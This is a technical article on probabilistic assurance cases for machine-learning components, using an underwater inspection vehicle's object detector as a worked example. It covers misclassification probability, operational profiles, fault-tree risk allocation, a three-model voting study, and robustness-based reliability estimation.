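# Probabilistic Assurance Arguments for Machine-Learning Components

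## Assurance cases, failure probabilities and operational profiles

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. A case for a robot in a sheltered harbour does not apply to the same robot in the open sea, because the use is different. European engineers have relied on safety cases for decades, and British nuclear regulation requires them, as Dong, Huang and colleagues recount in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021).

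A probabilistic assurance argument is a case, or one branch of a case, whose claims are about probabilities, for example that a component fails no more than once in ten thousand uses. In machine learning the component is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to label inputs, such as camera images, as "pipe" or "oil barrel". The argument has to connect the tolerable risk for a whole machine to a count of right and wrong labels, and most of the difficulty is in making that connection.

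Dong and colleagues worked through an example with an autonomous underwater vehicle. Such vehicles inspect pipelines, oil rigs and wind turbines at close range, so a navigation error can damage expensive equipment. The team ran a customised BlueROV2, a small robot with eight thrusters, a stereo camera and a sonar, in a simulated wave tank. On each mission it follows a set of way-points, inspects assigned objects while keeping a minimum distance from them, avoids obstacles and then docks in a cage. The wave tank contains six objects: the docking cage, a pipe, an oil barrel, a floating ball, a gas tank and a gas canister. A neural network called YOLOv3 detects and labels them in the camera images. If it mislabels an object, the path planner works from incorrect information, and the team's hazard analysis lists erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision and a failed inspection among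 the possible results.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and side-claims

Suppose the builders of this vehicle want to persuade an assessor of the claim that its detector recognises the docking cage well enough for the vehicle to dock alone. Their evidence is a report on several thousand test images of the cage. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that the detector's error rate on the test images is a fair guide to its error rate on a mission.

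The reasoning holds only if the test images show the cage in the same mix of distances, lighting and water clarity that the vehicle will meet. This condition is a side-claim. If it is false, the main claim does not follow, even if the test report is accurate. A side-claim therefore needs its own support, which here could be a comparison of the test images with footage from the site.

These four terms come from Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), one of two common notations for drawing a case as a diagram. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the consultancy that developed the notation, defines a claim as a statement that someone can assess as true or false. Adelard staff later studied real safety cases and found that a handful of argument moves kept coming back. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of templates for autonomous systems, list five of these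 "blocks":

- decomposition, which splits a claim into parts;
- substitution, which swaps a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one;
- concretion, which gives a vague term a precise meaning;
- calculation or proof, which derives a value;
- evidence incorporation, which attaches evidence directly to a claim.

A probabilistic argument relies heavily on concretion and calculation, because it must replace "well enough" with a number and show how that number was derived. The templates often omit side-claims to save space, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a real case would have to state and justify them.

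The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s and differs from the first more in vocabulary than in ideas. Its reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England.

| Role in the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that needs support | Claim | Goal |
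| Reasoning that links statements | Argument | Strategy |
| Item of support | Evidence | Solution |
| Condition or reason behind a step | Side-claim | Assumption or justification |
| Scope and definitions | "Other" node | Context |

The choice of notation can matter in the fourth row. SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated, whereas a CAE side-claim must be justified. A statistical argument rests on many modelling assumptions, and an author who records them all as GSN assumptions defends none of them. A GSN author can instead write each condition as a goal and support it like any other. Neither notation makes an argument sound, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The diagram does help a reviewer see which step to challenge.

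### From "adequately tested" to a failure rate

Most claims in most safety cases are qualitative, such as Adelard's examples "Unit testing is complete" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified". "The detector was adequately tested" is also qualitative. Two competent reviewers can read the same test report and disagree about whether the testing was adequate, with no further fact to settle the matter. The builders could make a more precise claim, such as that the tests covered all six objects at three distances. A reviewer could check that claim, but would still not know how often the detector is wrong.

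A probabilistic version would be that the chance of the detector mislabeling the next object it meets is below 1 in 1,000. It is clear what would make this claim false, and unlike a claim of adequacy, it can be used in a calculation for the whole vehicle. Qualitative claims are still appropriate for matters such as staff competence, where no failure rate measures what an assessor wants to know.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) argues that the uncertainty machine learning introduces is most naturally stated in probabilities. With conventional software, an engineer can trace a written requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody writes a requirement for what, for example, an oil barrel looks like in murky water. The training data stand in for that requirement, and at best they describe the problem incompletely.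 Inspecting the network does not help much either, because its inner workings are opaque, so its behaviour on new images can look random to the people responsible for it.

They acknowledge that engineers have long disputed the use of failure probabilities for ordinary software, where the same input gives the same output every time. They also concede that the features of neural networks that make failure probabilities attractive make those probabilities notoriously hard to estimate. The argument therefore gives a reason to want a failure probability but leaves open whether anyone can estimate one well.

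Another reason to make claims about how often a machine-learning component fails is that it is almost certain to make mistakes. A claim that conventional code contains no faults is ambitious but might be true, whereas a claim that an image classifier makes no mistakes is almost always false, as its own test results usually show. The vehicle's detector, trained in the normal way, reached a mean average precision of about 0.92 on test images, where 1 is perfect. Networks of this kind also tend to lack robustness, so a change too small to alter what an image shows can flip the label.

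### pfd, pmi and the operational profile

Reliability engineers already had a measure for systems that act only when called upon, the probability of failure on demand (pfd). It is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand, or equivalently the long-run fraction of independent demands on which it fails. The standard example of such a system is the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, which sits idle until a demand arrives. For systems in continuous control, such as flight software, engineers count failures per unit of time instead.

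A classifier resembles the shutdown system, with each image as a demand. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore adapted the pfd into the misclassification probability (pmi), the chance that the classifier mislabels one input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. They write it as λ:

$$\lambda = \int_{x \in \mathcal{X}} I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

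Here 𝒳 is the set of all possible inputs, and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels input x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution over the inputs that the system meets in use. The integral sums the classifier's errors, weighting each by how likely its input is to occur, so an error on a common view of the docking cage adds far more than an error on an image that the vehicle will almost never see.

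An invented case makes the weighting visible. Say the detector mislabels 1 image in 1,000 in clear water and 1 in 50 in murky water, and that nine-tenths of its images come from clear water. Then

$$\lambda = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0029,$$

or about 3 errors in 1,000 images. Move the vehicle to a site where half the images are murky and λ rises to 0.0105, more than three times as high. The network is the same network. A pmi therefore belongs to a classifier together with a profile, and a supplier who quotes one without the other has left out half the claim.

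For the same reason, the test error, which is the share of test images that a model gets wrong, estimates the pmi only when the test images are a fair sample from the operational profile. They often aren't, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of images of each object so that the model does well on all of them. A vehicle that always follows one pipeline encounters a very different mix.

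The integral in the definition counts all mislabellings equally, but for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues restrict the safety claim to mistakes that bear on safety. The usual statistics also assume that successive inputs are independent, which video frames are not. If the detector mistakes the cage for a barrel in one frame, it will very likely do so in the next. Dong and colleagues therefore count only one input per object, the first frame in which the object is large enough in the camera's view to register.

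The pmi still describes only the classifier. A wrong label causes damage only if the rest of the vehicle acts on it, and a conservative planner or a working sonar may prevent that.

### Chance in the world and doubt in the assessor

The statement "the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities, which express different kinds of uncertainty. The 1 in 10,000 expresses aleatory uncertainty about the system in operation, because even someone who knew the failure rate exactly could not predict which demand would fail. The 95% expresses the assessor's epistemic uncertainty, because the assessor does not know the failure rate and is judging whether it lies below the stated bound. Confidence is the measure of this second kind of uncertainty. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes a dependability case as supporting a claim at a particular level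 of confidence.

Testing a finished system changes what the assessor can reasonably believe about its failure rate, but not the rate itself. Retraining the network changes the rate, and can leave the assessor less sure of it because the earlier test results came from the old network.

The two numbers also trade against each other. Imagine an assessor who begins with no reason to prefer one value of the pfd to another, and who then watches n independent demands pass without a failure. Bayes' rule gives her confidence that the pfd is below some bound p:

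$$\text{confidence} = 1 - (1-p)^{\,n+1}$$

After 30,000 demands without a failure, an assessor can be about 95% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can be 99% confident that it is below roughly 1 in 6,500, but only about 26% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. Anyone who quotes a bound should therefore quote the confidence too.

Her starting belief affects all three figures. Zhao and colleagues, in the 2020 framework, warn that an apparently neutral starting belief like hers adds unjustified assumptions and can produce dangerously optimistic answers when failures are rare. The 95% also depends on the demands being independent and coming from the operational profile. If either claim is poorly supported, her confidence should be lower than the formula gives.

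### Vertical and horizontal completeness

Xingyu Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, assessed the completeness of his group's assurance case in slides for a project workshop in September 2021. Zhao (2021), in *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, called the case end-to-end "vertically", because a chain of methods runs from the top claim down to the evidence, but incomplete "horizontally", because other claims alongside that chain had not been developed. Dong and colleagues describe their published version the same way.

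Dong and colleagues divide the detector's job into four functions: classifying an object, locating it in the image, detecting it in time, and tracking it afterwards. They give a full argument only for classification. They don't develop the claims about security, interpretability, or the parts of the vehicle that involve no machine learning. They explain that some of the missing branches are generic and covered elsewhere, while others are hard to argue in general and need expert judgement case by case. A vehicle could therefore meet its classification target and still hit the pipe because it labelled the pipe correctly but two seconds too late.

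"Vertically complete" is best read as a description of the method, because the chain of methods is unbroken but not every step has a real figure. The group favours human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for the top of the chain, but Zhao notes the lack of statistical data for setting such a target. Anyone reusing the method for a real vehicle would have to find that figure first.

### From the 2020 framework to the 2022 article

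The argument developed over about two years. The 2020 framework by Zhao and colleagues used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), took the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as its main measure, and applied only to networks that do not change once in service. In the first stage, evidence from development, such as formal checks of robustness, gave an assessor some initial confidence in a bound on the pfd. In the second, operating records raised or lowered that confidence. The paper illustrated the steps with small numerical examples and left case studies for later.

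The 2021 workshop paper turned one of the framework's ideas, combining robustness checks with operational testing, into a working four-step procedure for estimating the pmi. Zhao and colleagues tried it on three artificial datasets of points in a square and two standard small-image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10. The paper won the best-paper award at AISafety, a workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

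In their 2022 journal article, Dong and colleagues put the procedure back inside a full safety case. They switched from GSN to CAE, borrowed upper-level templates from Bloomfield and colleagues, and added methods for deriving the classifier's target from the risk to the whole vehicle. Besides the underwater vehicle, they report trials on a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs and on a hospital tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients.

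Xingyu Zhao, Alec Banks and Xiaowei Huang co-wrote all three papers, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped fund the papers and the Adelard templates. The later papers extend and repair the earlier ones but do not independently confirm them.

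## Setting the system's safety target and deriving the component's

A limit on the detector's misclassification probability (pmi) has to come from a limit on harm. For the underwater vehicle, somebody must first decide how often a mission may end in harm, such as a struck pipeline. Engineers can then use that figure to work out how often the detector may mislabel an object.

### How much risk is tolerable

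For conventional machinery, safety standards often supply the system's safety target. In 2022, the existing standards did not fit systems with learned components and were still being revised, so Dong and colleagues turned to the general principles that regulators apply in other fields.

British law requires operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would take too much money or effort for the risk it removes. The requirement tightens as technology improves, which suits a young field like machine learning. However, it does not set a numerical target, and a machine can be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous to use. ALARP therefore also needs an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of the money or effort required to meet it.

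French railway law sets such a limit by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, a rule known in English as Globally At Least Equivalent (GALE). The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar test to new medical devices, which must be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Both rules require a comparable system with a record of its failures. Developers often use machine learning for jobs that no earlier machine could do, in which case no such system exists.

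Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) sets a safety target without comparing the new system to a predecessor. It requires that the system not add significantly to the natural death rate of the group least likely to die, in practice school-age children. Because MEM is based on deaths, it has little bearing on an unmanned vehicle whose most likely accident is denting a pipe.

The remaining option is to base the target on how safely people do the job now. Researchers on self-driving cars have considered targets ranging from matching human drivers to being a hundred times safer, in units such as deaths per mile, and work on medical diagnosis has used doctors as the benchmark. Dong and colleagues think this is the most promising approach for many systems with learned components. Civil aviation set its targets in a similar way, from historical accident rates. The underwater vehicle's target still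 can't be set this way because data on divers and remote operators are missing, and the team urges manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting them.

Even with good records, a developer who uses human performance as the benchmark must choose whether to compare accidents per mission or per year. If the vehicle has the same accident rate per mission as divers but goes out ten times as often, the pipeline's owner can expect ten times as many accidents a year. Zhao places the choice of a tolerable risk outside the assurance framework and expects regulators or industry standards to supply it eventually. Until they do, a developer has to propose a figure and defend it in the assurance case like any other claim.

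### Finding the hazards

The figure also needs a defined failure event. Dong and colleagues began by turning the vehicle's mission into a list of required properties, such as keeping a safe distance from each asset. Different parties care about different properties. A wind-farm owner, for example, worries about the turbines, while the inspection company also worries about its vehicle. Violating any of these properties counts as a system failure.

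The researchers looked for possible failures using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming method that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes how they applied its four steps to the same vehicle. First, the organisers fix the scope and assemble a team of specialists. Second, the specialists divide the system into parts, called nodes, and map the flows of data and control between them. Third, for each node, they combine an attribute, such as "data value", with a guide word, such as "no", "less" or "wrong", to describe a departure from the design. Fourth, they record what could cause each departure, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

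The guide words force the team to consider failures that nobody would have thought of unprompted. Some of the traditional words needed new meanings for machine learning: "less" once meant too little water in a pipe and now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also added words, among them "incapable", for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. They applied the method to the vehicle as a whole, to the process of building the model, and to the inside of the network. A few entries from the two papers show the range:

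| Where | Departure from design | Cause | Possible result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow from camera to classifier | No action | Brief loss of sensor data | Erratic trajectory | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| Data flow from detector to path planner | Wrong value | Misclassification | Unsafe distance to assets | Minimum classifier reliability for critical objects |
| Labelling of training images | Wrong label | Human error | Low prediction accuracy | Sanity check on labels |
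| Collection of training data | Attack | Contaminated data | Data poisoning | Check on where the data came from |

In the version by Qi and colleagues, the remedy in the second row is "classifier reliability for critical objects >X". HAZOP gives no value for X, because it identifies hazards without measuring them. It can also miss hazards. Qi and colleagues concede that the choice of guide words is quite subjective, and any hazard the team overlooks counts as zero in every later calculation. The team also has to repeat the study, since a remedy can introduce new safety properties. An acoustic guidance system, for example, can fail in its own ways.

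### Following one mistake through the vehicle

A HAZOP table can list several causes and several consequences for one deviation without showing which cause leads to which consequence. Dong and colleagues therefore write out each chain of events, from an initial cause through intermediate events to a final consequence.

Their worked example traces a chain from the misclassification of an asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance. In the vehicle's software, the detector passes its results to the rest of the system, the planner computes a path and a series of way-points, and the control driver runs the thrusters to reach them. If the planner receives wrong information about what lies ahead, the vehicle can come too close even when everything downstream of the detector works correctly.

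Chains that end in the same accident then become branches of a fault tree. The accident, or top event, is at the top, the component failures, or basic events, are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the events below it occurs, and when those events are rare, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur together, and its probability is the product of theirs only if they are independent.

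A fault tree gives a single accident probability once the gates and the probabilities of the basic events are fixed, but many combinations of component failure rates can meet the same target for tolerable risk. For example, engineers could require a better detector, or accept the detector and buy a better sonar. Dong and colleagues have the engineers start with a trial allocation of probabilities, check its effect on the top event, identify which component matters most, and adjust the allocation or the design. The classifier may need several rounds of retraining before it can meet its allocated failure probability.

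### An invented allocation

Suppose the tolerable risk of losing the safe distance is 10⁻⁴ per mission. The vehicle loses it only if the detector mislabels an object and a sonar check then fails to catch the mistake. The sonar misses 1% of such errors. This is an AND gate, so

$$P(\text{lost distance}) = P(\text{misclassification}) \times P(\text{sonar misses it} \mid \text{misclassification}).$$

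If the two failures are independent, the last term is 0.01. The detector is then allowed to make a dangerous mistake on one mission in a hundred, because 10⁻² × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.

A camera and a sonar use different physics, which makes independence sound plausible. Yet a cloud of bubbles can blur an image and scatter a sound pulse at the same moment. Suppose that 10% of misclassifications come from conditions that also defeat the sonar, and that the sonar misses its usual 1% of the rest. The last term becomes

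$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109,$$

and the limit on misclassification falls to 10⁻⁴ / 0.109, or about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ per mission. The detector now has to be almost eleven times better, although neither component has changed.

The pmi is a probability per input, so the limit for the mission must be divided by the number of inputs. If the vehicle meets 50 objects on a mission and each counts as one input, the limit is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or one dangerous mistake in roughly 55,000 encounters. Dividing by 50 is conservative because adding the risks of 50 encounters can overstate the chance of at least one accident but never understates it, even if the bad encounters come in clusters.

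The shared fraction has more influence on the answer than anything else in the example:

| Misclassifications that also defeat the sonar | Limit per mission | Limit per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Trial allocations show where to spend money. If the sonar shares 10% of the detector's errors, upgrading to one that misses 0.1% of the remaining errors would relax the detector's limit by 8%. Halving the shared fraction to 5% would relax it by more than 80%, but an engineer who assumed the two components' errors were independent would buy the better sonar instead.

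In an assurance case, the 10% is a side-claim and needs evidence, such as tests of both sensors on the same difficult scenes. The example also allocates all of the tolerable risk to the detector. In a real fault tree, thruster faults and navigation errors would appear alongside misclassification under an OR gate and account for part of that risk. If they accounted for half, the detector's limit would drop to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating even the looser limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take well over 100,000 error-free encounters.

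### Three language models and a vote

Measured evidence on combinations of learned components is relatively scarce. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) provides some from a chemistry pipeline in which a language model reads an image of a European Chemicals Agency web page and returns the codes of the hazard statements listed there. The researchers gave the same pages to three models and kept each code that a majority reported.

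Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times. Of the 270 calls, three were lost to server errors. An answer counted as correct only if its whole set of codes matched the agency's record. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement, but their failure rates differed widely on the seven with more than one. The failure probabilities below combine both groups, assuming that 80% of requests in use would concern substances with more than one statement.

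| Configuration | Wrong answers, substances with several statements | Failure probability per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, estimated from the voted answers | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The intervals come from an existing method for assessing single models. Each shows how far the average estimate moves as the assessor's starting beliefs vary, but does not include the uncertainty from a small sample. Voting did much better than the weakest model and better than the middle one, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. When one of three models rarely fails, most of the remaining risk is that the other two will outvote it. Tunctürk and colleagues advise designers to compare a redundant system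 with its best member, since that is what they would otherwise deploy.

The vote can fail too, for example through a fault in the code that counts it. If the voter fails with probability θ_V, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

$$\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi.$$

The system's probability of failure can never be lower than the voter's, θ_V, however many models take part. In the calculation, a voter that failed on one request in a thousand made little difference. When the voter failed on 5% of requests, the system's interval became 0.083 to 0.108, hardly better than the middle model alone, and at 10% the vote was worse than that model. For the same reason, the underwater vehicle's fault tree needs a separate basic event for failure of the logic that lets the sonar override the camera.

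Shared causes of failure had little effect on the estimate. The team assumed that some fraction of the best model's failures had a cause that made all three models fail together, and that all other failures were independent. Raising this fraction from zero to one moved the upper end of the system's interval only from 0.062 to 0.072. The change was small largely because of the formula. GPT-5-mini, the best model, almost never failed, so even counting all its failures as shared adds little, and the formula leaves out any cause that makes Gemini and Qwen fail but not GPT-5-mini. On substances with several statements, independence implies that Gemini and Qwen fail together about 4% of the time. If Qwen failed every time Gemini did, the figure would be 10%, and the vote would do no better than Gemini alone.

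We cannot tell from the data which is closer to the truth. If failures were independent, both weaker models should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance and Qwen's were on three others. With so few substances involved, there would be no overlap by chance four times out of seven. The only wrong vote happened because a server error removed Gemini from one run on acetone. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a code. The calculated interval does not account for this fallback rule.

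All of these figures are weakly supported because they rest on only nine substances, which the team picked ad hoc, and repeated readings of the same page are not independent requests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.004 to 0.335 and the interval for the calculated vote widened to 0.048 to 0.407, so the data no longer showed a difference between them. The agreement between the calculated and observed votes is also weaker support than it appears, because both came from the same runs.

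### When a fault tree is too static

A fault tree records which combinations of failures cause an accident. Some trees include a gate that requires one failure to come before another, but an ordinary tree cannot represent a vehicle whose mistakes change the images its camera captures next.

The timing of errors can matter more than their rate. Suppose the vehicle comes too close only after five wrong labels in a row, and the detector mislabels 1% of frames. If errors were independent, the chance that a run of five begins at a given frame would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If instead 90% of wrong labels are followed by another in the next frame, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 150, even though the error rate is still 1%. A fault tree with a single basic event for misclassification can't represent this difference. Counting only the first frame of each object, as Dong and colleagues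 do, keeps the inputs independent but ignores whether the detector later corrects itself.

In such cases the engineers need a model of the whole loop, in which the camera image leads to an estimate, the estimate to an action, and the action to a new position and a new image. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) built such a model from test data in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They divide the machine's possible states, such as its position and speed, into small tiles. For each tile, they record the perception system's outputs and calculate a confidence interval for how often each one occurs. The controller and the physics, which they treat as known, determine where the machine can go next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a network of states in which each perception output has a range of probabilities instead of a single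 value.

A program called a model checker then searches those ranges for the worst case and finds a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that the machine completes its task safely. The guarantee has two layers:

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,\Pr(\text{safe run}) \ge 1-\beta\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability describes chance in the world, and the outer one expresses confidence in the data behind the model. For a new environment, the team collects new data and calculates the probability that the perception system's true behaviour there still lies within the old intervals. That probability, 1 − γ, replaces 1 − α. The structure suits an assurance case well because a change of site lowers confidence in the safety claim without changing the claim itself.

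The experiments were simple. In the first, a simulated agent had to reach a point on a flat square without hitting two walls, and random noise stood in for a camera. With α at 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a start close to the goal. The second used real image processing on a standard test problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The guaranteed probability was 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car was already close to the top and moving at or near full speed.

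The check on new environments separated familiar from unfamiliar ones perfectly, with a median confidence between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment and zero for all ten shifted ones. But these cases were easy, since even the mildest of the ten shifts cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell whether to count them as familiar or unfamiliar. They also report the median confidence across tiles, whereas the formal guarantee applies to their most conservative version, which uses the worst tile. A vehicle could pass on the median and still have a poor model of the few tiles next to the pipeline.

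The guarantees can also be very loose. In the unshifted environment, the simulated agent succeeded every time, but the model checker could guarantee only a 58% chance of success. In a side experiment on tile size, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the bound from 0.036 to 0.9998. An assessor who sees a low bound therefore cannot immediately tell whether the machine is dangerous or the model is too coarse.

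Finer tiles soon require too much computation. Both experiments divided a two-dimensional space, into 576 tiles for the agent and 1,008 for the car. The underwater vehicle can move and turn in six ways, and 24 divisions along each, as in the first experiment, would produce about 190 million tiles, even without including its speed. Peper and colleagues suggest varying the size of the tiles to reduce their number. Another option is to keep the fault tree for the whole mission and build a closed-loop model only for a short phase in which timing matters, such as the last few metres before the docking cage. The result can then be used in the tree as the probability of a single event.

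## Estimating misclassification probability from robustness tests and usage data

The invented allocation for the underwater vehicle limited the detector's misclassification probability (pmi) to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. To check that limit directly, an assessor would have to pay people to label well over 100,000 images drawn at random from real missions. Dong and colleagues propose a reliability assessment model, a statistical procedure for estimating a failure probability, that extracts more information from each label. The assessor makes many slightly altered copies of a labelled image, gives each copy the original's label, and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. She then weights the result by how often images of that kind occur in the vehicle's missions. The copies require computing time instead of human labour.

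### Robustness to the right label

Tests on altered copies of an input usually measure robustness, which is how far a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. Some methods search for a single small change that flips the label. Others estimate the proportion of small changes that flip it. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) surveys these methods. The proportion is more useful for assurance because almost no large network withstands every small change and the tolerable risk is seldom zero.

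Neither measurement shows that the labels are right. A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters the answer, and it is wrong about every cat. Dong and colleagues therefore measure astuteness, which is robustness against the true label. For a small region η of the input space with true label y, they define it as

$$R(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I[M(x) = y]\; Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\, dx,$$

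where M(x) is the classifier's answer, I[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and Op(x | x ∈ η) is the distribution of the inputs that fall inside the region. R is then the chance of a correct label for a random input from the region, and 1 − R is the region's error rate.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines "astute" more strictly than Dong and colleagues do. Under its definition, a classifier is astute at an image only if it correctly labels every point within a given distance. A classifier that mislabels one in a million of those points is not astute at that image, but the mistake adds only a millionth to the error rate that Dong and colleagues use.

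Conventional software often doesn't need such local measurements. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of a calculator that ignores spaces and so returns the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25". An image classifier, however, may label two nearly identical photographs differently, so one correct answer is weak evidence about similar images. The operational profile gives how often each kind of input occurs, and local robustness gives how often the classifier labels variants of that input correctly.

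Zhao warns against counting the same variation twice. If an assessor has tested the classifier on a fair random sample of real inputs, the results already include the errors caused by noise in those inputs, so she should not add a further penalty for poor robustness.

### How far apart the classes lie

An altered copy of an image can keep the original's label only if the alteration has not turned it into a picture of something else. To find out how much alteration is safe, Dong and colleagues rely on a property that Yang and colleagues call r-separation. A dataset is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where distance is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images of pipes are always at least 2r from images of barrels, a region of radius r around a pipe cannot overlap a region of radius r around a barrel, so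 no copy can have both labels.

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes in the training images of four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection from a larger photo library).

| Dataset | Usual alteration in robustness tests | Smallest gap between classes (2r) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
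| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

They first removed three of the 73,257 SVHN images: two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar exceptions.

Dong and colleagues write that r is normally three to seven times the usual alteration. Yang and colleagues compare the alteration with the full gap, 2r, and their figure fits only the first three rows. In those rows, r is about 1.5 to 3.7 times the alteration. An assessor who mistook the full gap for r would draw overlapping regions, and a copy in the overlap would have two labels.

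The gap is also measured only from the images collected so far. New images can shrink it but not widen it, so Dong and colleagues recommend monitoring r as labelled data come in and redoing the division into cells if r changes significantly.

### A weighted sum over cells

The model divides the input space into m cells, each small enough to contain only one true label. The pmi, λ, is then

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\, \lambda_i,$$

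where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate inside that cell. The product counts no variation twice, because λᵢ applies only to inputs that have already landed in the cell.

Take an invented input space with four cells:

| Cell | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution to the pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
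| 3 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| All | 1.00 | – | 0.016 |

The classifier mislabels 1.6% of the inputs it receives. The unweighted mean of the four error rates is 5.75%, more than three times as high, because it weights the rarely used fourth cell as heavily as the first. Dong and colleagues call this mean the average cell unastuteness, and it equals the pmi when all cells are used equally. Cell 4 receives only one input in twenty but accounts for more than 60% of the errors.

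In practice nobody knows the shares or the error rates exactly, so the assessor has to estimate both for each cell and carry the uncertainty through to the total.

### Steps 1 and 2: cells and their share of use

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each belongs to one of two classes, which one can picture as red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a classifier and then give an upper bound on the chance that it mislabels the next random point.

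In step 1, the assessor estimates r and picks a cell size. The team estimated r as 0.004013 from the distances between points with different labels, and chose square cells 0.004 wide. The square holds 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells. They call 0.004 the cell's radius, although it is the full width. In general, half the width must be smaller than r.

In step 2, the assessor estimates how often inputs land in each cell. Most of the 62,500 cells contain few data points or none, so counting points per cell would give very rough shares. The team used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds up the bumps. Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, gives the formula for n data points X₁ to Xₙ in d dimensions:

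$$\widehat{Op}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right).$$

K is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and has little effect on the result. The result depends much more on the bandwidth h, which sets the width of the bump. If h is too small, the estimate is jagged, with many accidental peaks, and if h is too large, it smooths away real peaks. The team chose h = 0.2 by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data.

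The formula in the article by Dong and colleagues has h in the factor in front of the sum, where a two-dimensional problem needs h². Code that uses the printed formula with h = 0.2 gives a density five times too low.

Because the cells are small, the share of each is roughly the density at its centre times its volume, v:

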